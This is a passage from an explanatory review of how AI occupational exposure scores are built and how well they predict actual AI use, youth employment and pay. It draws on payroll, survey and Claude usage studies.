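| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
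| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 by hand and give step 3 to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three steps as a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI then does step 2 even though it usually fails at that step and the worker would be quicker.

The paper's main result is that whether a step is worth giving to AI depends on the neighbouring steps as well as on the step itself, so the order of the work matters. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps come one after the other, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Both versions of the job would get the same exposure score.

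In the model, the worker always spots a failure from the final output. The chain in the three-step example succeeds only about one time in four, so the worker has to catch roughly three bad results for every good one. That assumption may be realistic for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but it is much less realistic for a polished report built on the wrong data.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 human exposure labels with records of which tasks people use Claude for. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of steps, and matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task.

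In both datasets, steps with recorded AI use were next to each other more often than expected by chance, though the runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to have recorded AI use if the task next to it did too.

The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. The business processes with more scattered exposed steps had less AI use than others with the same share of exposed steps. The researchers found no clear effect in O\*NET. They suggest that the pattern appears only where someone has recorded the real order of the work, which is plausible. But the business data are thin, with AI use recorded for only 4% of steps, and the labels come from a rough match of wording. None of the tests shows that rearranging work would cause people to use more AI.

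### Work that is not on the list

Lund and colleagues argue that a list of separate tasks leaves out much of what connects them, including trust, relationships and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words). For example, an experienced receptionist may know which patients will panic at a vague message, and no task statement covers that. As evidence, they cite the study by Yin and colleagues, in which the three newer models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. That fits the argument, but raters would disagree about mixed jobs anyway, because they have to guess whether the hands-on part takes up more than half the time.

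An occupation's score also averages over people who share a job title but do different work. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked workers to rank their tasks by duration, the average correlation between one person's ranking and the group's was 0.67 for lawyers and 0.46 for customer service representatives. A survey of individual workers, like the British one behind the nine-model index, can pick up some of these differences.

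The list also changes slowly. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 that re-rated, dropped or added tasks, and Bouquet and Sheffi warn that the list may understate new kinds of work because of the delay. O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label examples and review output for AI companies. The contractors who rated tasks for the 2023 paper seem to fit that description.

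### Other countries and policy

Researchers who use the scores in other countries have to match American occupations to local ones. Lund and colleagues describe two cases. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot use, and could include only those with a clean match between the two classifications. In the United Kingdom, Serôdio converted the scores to British occupation codes, which means assuming that the paired occupations are equivalent.

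People with the same job title can do different work in different countries. A bookkeeper in a country where small firms keep paper ledgers and deal in cash has different tasks from an American bookkeeper, but would get the American score. Mouchel and colleagues, whose newer index also uses O\*NET, say that nobody has established whether it transfers to other labour markets.

Lund and colleagues complain that policy analysts use the scores to ask which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, often leaving out the limitations stated in the original paper and the newer methods that address them. The choice of weights alone could change who gets help. A retraining programme for the 25 most exposed occupations would include telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks under the core-and-supplemental weights, but actuaries and economists under the time weights.

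### The case for keeping the task approach

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if the official task list does not represent how people do most of the work in an occupation, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated."

The best argument for continuing to score tasks is that scoring whole occupations would hide more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane on the American shift away from routine work between 1960 and 1998. Most of that shift happened within occupations, as computers changed what people did under the same job titles, so counting only the people in each occupation would have missed most of it.

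Some results also hold up under better measurement. Weighting tasks by time changes the ranking of the most exposed occupations but leaves the 25 least exposed unchanged. In both datasets that Demirer and colleagues used, a larger share of exposed steps went with more AI use, even after they allowed for how scattered those steps were. Researchers can improve the weights and record the order of work while keeping the task list. Tacit knowledge and missing tasks are harder to deal with, because new weights only divide time among the tasks already listed.

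## Whether exposure predicts AI use, employment and pay

Exposure would not show which jobs will disappear even if the task list and labels were perfect, because it covers both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If a model halves the time a task takes, an employer could cut the staff on that task by half, or keep them all and get twice as much done. The choice depends largely on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper.

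### From time saved to jobs lost or gained

Take an occupation in which workers spend half their time on exposed tasks, and suppose AI halves the time each of those tasks takes. Work that took an hour now takes 45 minutes, so each unit of output needs 25% less labour. If the price also falls by 25%, customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity of e, total hours are multiplied by

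0.75 × 0.75^(−e) = 0.75^(1 − e)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +54% | +15% |

The exposure score is the same in all three rows.

These figures assume that everyone adopts AI, labour is the only cost, and employers pass the whole saving on to customers. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by 12.5% instead, and hours fall by 14% even at an elasticity of 1. Partial adoption makes the changes smaller. If firms use AI for 45% of output, hours fall by about 6% rather than 13% at an elasticity of 0.5.

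A well-known forecast about radiology left out this step. Ten years ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. More than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, but radiologists are in short supply, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* An ageing population explains part of the shortage, so cheaper scan-reading can't be the whole cause. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports.

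### Exposure and actual use

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers online in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important work activities from O\*NET. They ticked the activities they do, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

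The researchers then compared AI use with the older exposure scores, which they took from GPT-4's version of the 2023 labels. The table shows what share of the variation in use each score explains.

| Score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Beta | 40% | 34% |
| Zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (abilities) | 53% | n/a |
| Webb (patents) | 23% | n/a |
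| Brynjolfsson and others, 2018 (machine learning) | 0.6% | n/a |

Bick and colleagues summarise the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the 2018 measure.

Explaining half the variation is a respectable result for labels that GPT-4 assigned about three years earlier. It also supports counting E2 tasks in full, at least for predicting use of 2026 chatbots. Alpha predicts use poorly, perhaps because the version based on GPT-4's labels hardly rises with the preparation a job needs. The version based on human labels does rise with preparation, so it might predict use better.

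The scores are much worse at predicting what a particular person does. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether that worker uses AI, and zeta explains 8%. Among people doing the same task, some use AI but most do not. The task itself explains 11% of the variation in AI use for that task, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference. Experience with AI may matter more. People who had already used AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation.

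Some occupations are also far from where their zeta scores would put them:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

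Bick and colleagues explain such gaps with a simple model in which a worker adopts AI for a task only if

productivity gain > barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + a remainder for that worker on that task

Medical secretaries handle confidential records, which makes it harder to use AI for their tasks. Repairers and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work, which may make it easier for them to use AI. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them directly.

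Some of the surprises are probably noise. The researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a rate of 60% in a sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The largest gaps also tend to contain the largest errors, so the result for construction equipment operators is too uncertain to support a theory.

### Why Claude's usage records are not an independent check

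Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a measure for Anthropic, called observed exposure, from records of what people do with Claude. It isn't an independent test of the 2023 scores, because it also relies on the 2023 labels. A task scores above zero only if those labels rate it as exposed and Claude's records show at least 100 work-related uses. Its score is then between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much of the use hands the task over to Claude rather than assisting a person.

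Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task the 2023 raters labelled E0 scores zero on the new measure, however often people use Claude for it. This guarantees some agreement between the two measures, and it means the new one can't identify tasks that the raters wrongly labelled E0.

The unfiltered records are better evidence. About 97% of recorded Claude use was for tasks that the 2023 scores rate as exposed, and 68% was for E1 tasks, which make up only about a seventh of the task list. These figures may still overstate how well the scores predict use, because the programs that match conversations to O\*NET tasks usually have the text but not the user's occupation, so they tend to choose generic tasks. Bick and colleagues note that one such program classified over 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.

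The mix of users also skews the records. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs but account for 0.7% of Claude conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted a Claude-based measure to match the workforce, its estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Usage records can capture automation that a survey of workers misses. Only 30% of customer service representatives told Bick and colleagues that they use AI, but Anthropic ranks the occupation second for observed exposure because businesses increasingly send its main tasks to Claude through their own software. An employer can automate a task without the worker opening a chatbot, and workers who lose their jobs that way drop out of the survey's figures for the occupation.

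### Young workers on US payrolls

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole.

In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues lead with a simpler comparison. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms and sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure,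 the gap was 15% in July 2025, so the rise in the headline figure from 16% to 19% reflects both a wider gap and a change of method.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% overall. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, since departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

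Brynjolfsson and colleagues also try to separate AI use that replaces workers from use that helps them, a distinction beta doesn't make. They use Anthropic's classification of whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common, by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use, but had no clear relationship with working together. This suggests displacement more strongly than a general fall in employment in exposed occupations does, though it relies on the same unrepresentative conversations.

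Two other results make the 19% less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP payroll data, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and not distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They also say that estimates adjusted for firm-wide changes, as the 16% figure was, have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

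### Studies that find little or no effect

In a 2025 working paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers by chatbot adoption and by whether employers encouraged it. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

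Comparing people within exposed occupations avoids many of the differences between workers in different jobs, such as programmers and cooks. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools were much weaker. Also, most of the American gap comes from young people whom employers never hired, and a study of people already in work could easily miss them.

Using a US government survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations with the highest observed exposure. They estimate that they could have detected a rise of about one percentage point. They also found that the rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds start jobs in those occupations had dropped by 14% since 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because young people who have never had a job often don't appear in unemployment figures by occupation. An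 analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale found no evidence that language models were affecting US employment or wages, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before late 2022. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when the pandemic gain had disappeared. That is a good reply to the pandemic explanation, but it does not rule out a slower change that began earlier.

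Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored all 19,265 O\*NET tasks by how far they consist of producing something, such as a draft or a calculation, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more producing work have had slower employment growth in every period since 2012, with no break in the pattern after 2022. Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad families of occupations. Within families, the relationship is only about a fifth as strong.

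Using the 2023 exposure scores, Gan finds that the link between higher exposure and weaker employment growth was stronger in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022. But the earlier period includes the pandemic, when exposed jobs did unusually well, so almost any later period would look worse by comparison. Gan does not treat the change as evidence of an AI effect. His longer trend shows that some white-collar work was falling behind for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, though it uses a different score and so can't show that exposed jobs in general have been falling behind since 2012.

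### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that people can do on a laptop at home are often jobs that a language model can help with. Remote work may make employers less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026) included both AI exposure and remote work in the same analysis of hiring. According to Gan's summary, the estimated effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. The British vacancy estimates also weakened after adjusting for remote work.

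In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll analysis, which reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They suspect the data explain the disagreement, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

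Their other argument is that exposed young workers did worse even in jobs that people can't do from home. This is not decisive, because the highly exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers and receptionists, two occupations in which Bick and colleagues found far less AI use than the scores predict (18% and 8%). Either employers are using AI in place of these workers rather than giving it to them, or something else, such as online banking, is shrinking those occupations.

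### Cognitive work and pay

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the 2023 scores mostly measure how much cognitive work an occupation involves, rather than its exposure to AI. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's version of the scores correlates at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.83 with an index of manual ability. More exposed occupations pay better on average, but they pay less once Rai adjusts for cognitive content. Webb's patent-based measure does not have this problem.

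Language models should mainly affect cognitive work, so an exposure score that ignored cognitive content would be suspicious. Bick and colleagues' results support this. Webb's measure explains 23% of the variation in AI use across occupations, and the two scores that Rai criticises explain about twice as much. Adjusting for cognitive content may therefore remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

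But Rai's point still matters for cause and effect. If demand for educated workers falls for some other reason, exposed jobs will suffer and the scores will seem to have predicted it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and is only marginally significant. They treat the two figures as a range, because education could be a separate cause or the route by which AI has its effect. Older workers in the same occupations show no similar gap, which counts against a general fall in demand for cognitive work, though a hiring slowdown would also hurt the young first.

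Exposure has predicted little about pay so far. In the payroll data, base salaries have followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The small relative fall in pay in Britain is not clear evidence of an AI effect either. Pay and employment also need not move together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, who argue that the outcome depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Pay can rise even as jobs disappear if the technology takes over the easy tasks, because the remaining work needs more expertise, but pay can fall if it takes over the expert tasks.

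### Official projections and workers' ability to adapt

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own exposure groupings, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agency says the categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation, and it cautions against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses exposure only as a starting point for its ten-year employment projections. In a presentation, it described using the scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. Its staff then researched those occupations individually. They expect AI to reduce employment in several office and administrative occupations, but project 7% growth in computer and mathematical ones, well above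 the average. Anthropic calculated from the 2023 scores that the two groups are almost equally exposed, at 90% and 94% respectively.

This also weakens one piece of evidence for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the agency projects slightly lower growth for occupations with higher observed exposure, and they counted this as some validation from independent analysts. The analysts were not fully independent, because they had used exposure scores to decide which occupations to examine. Still, the 2023 scores alone have no relationship with the projections, so the agency's staff apparently did not just copy them.

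Two equally exposed workers may also face very different prospects if they lose their jobs, for example because only one of them has savings and skills that many local employers want. Sam Manning, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Aguirre address this in a 2026 study. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they combine exposure with the characteristics of workers and places to assess who could adapt to losing a job to AI. Their approach could help an agency decide whom to support first if layoffs come, but the exposure scores can't be used to predict whether layoffs will happen.
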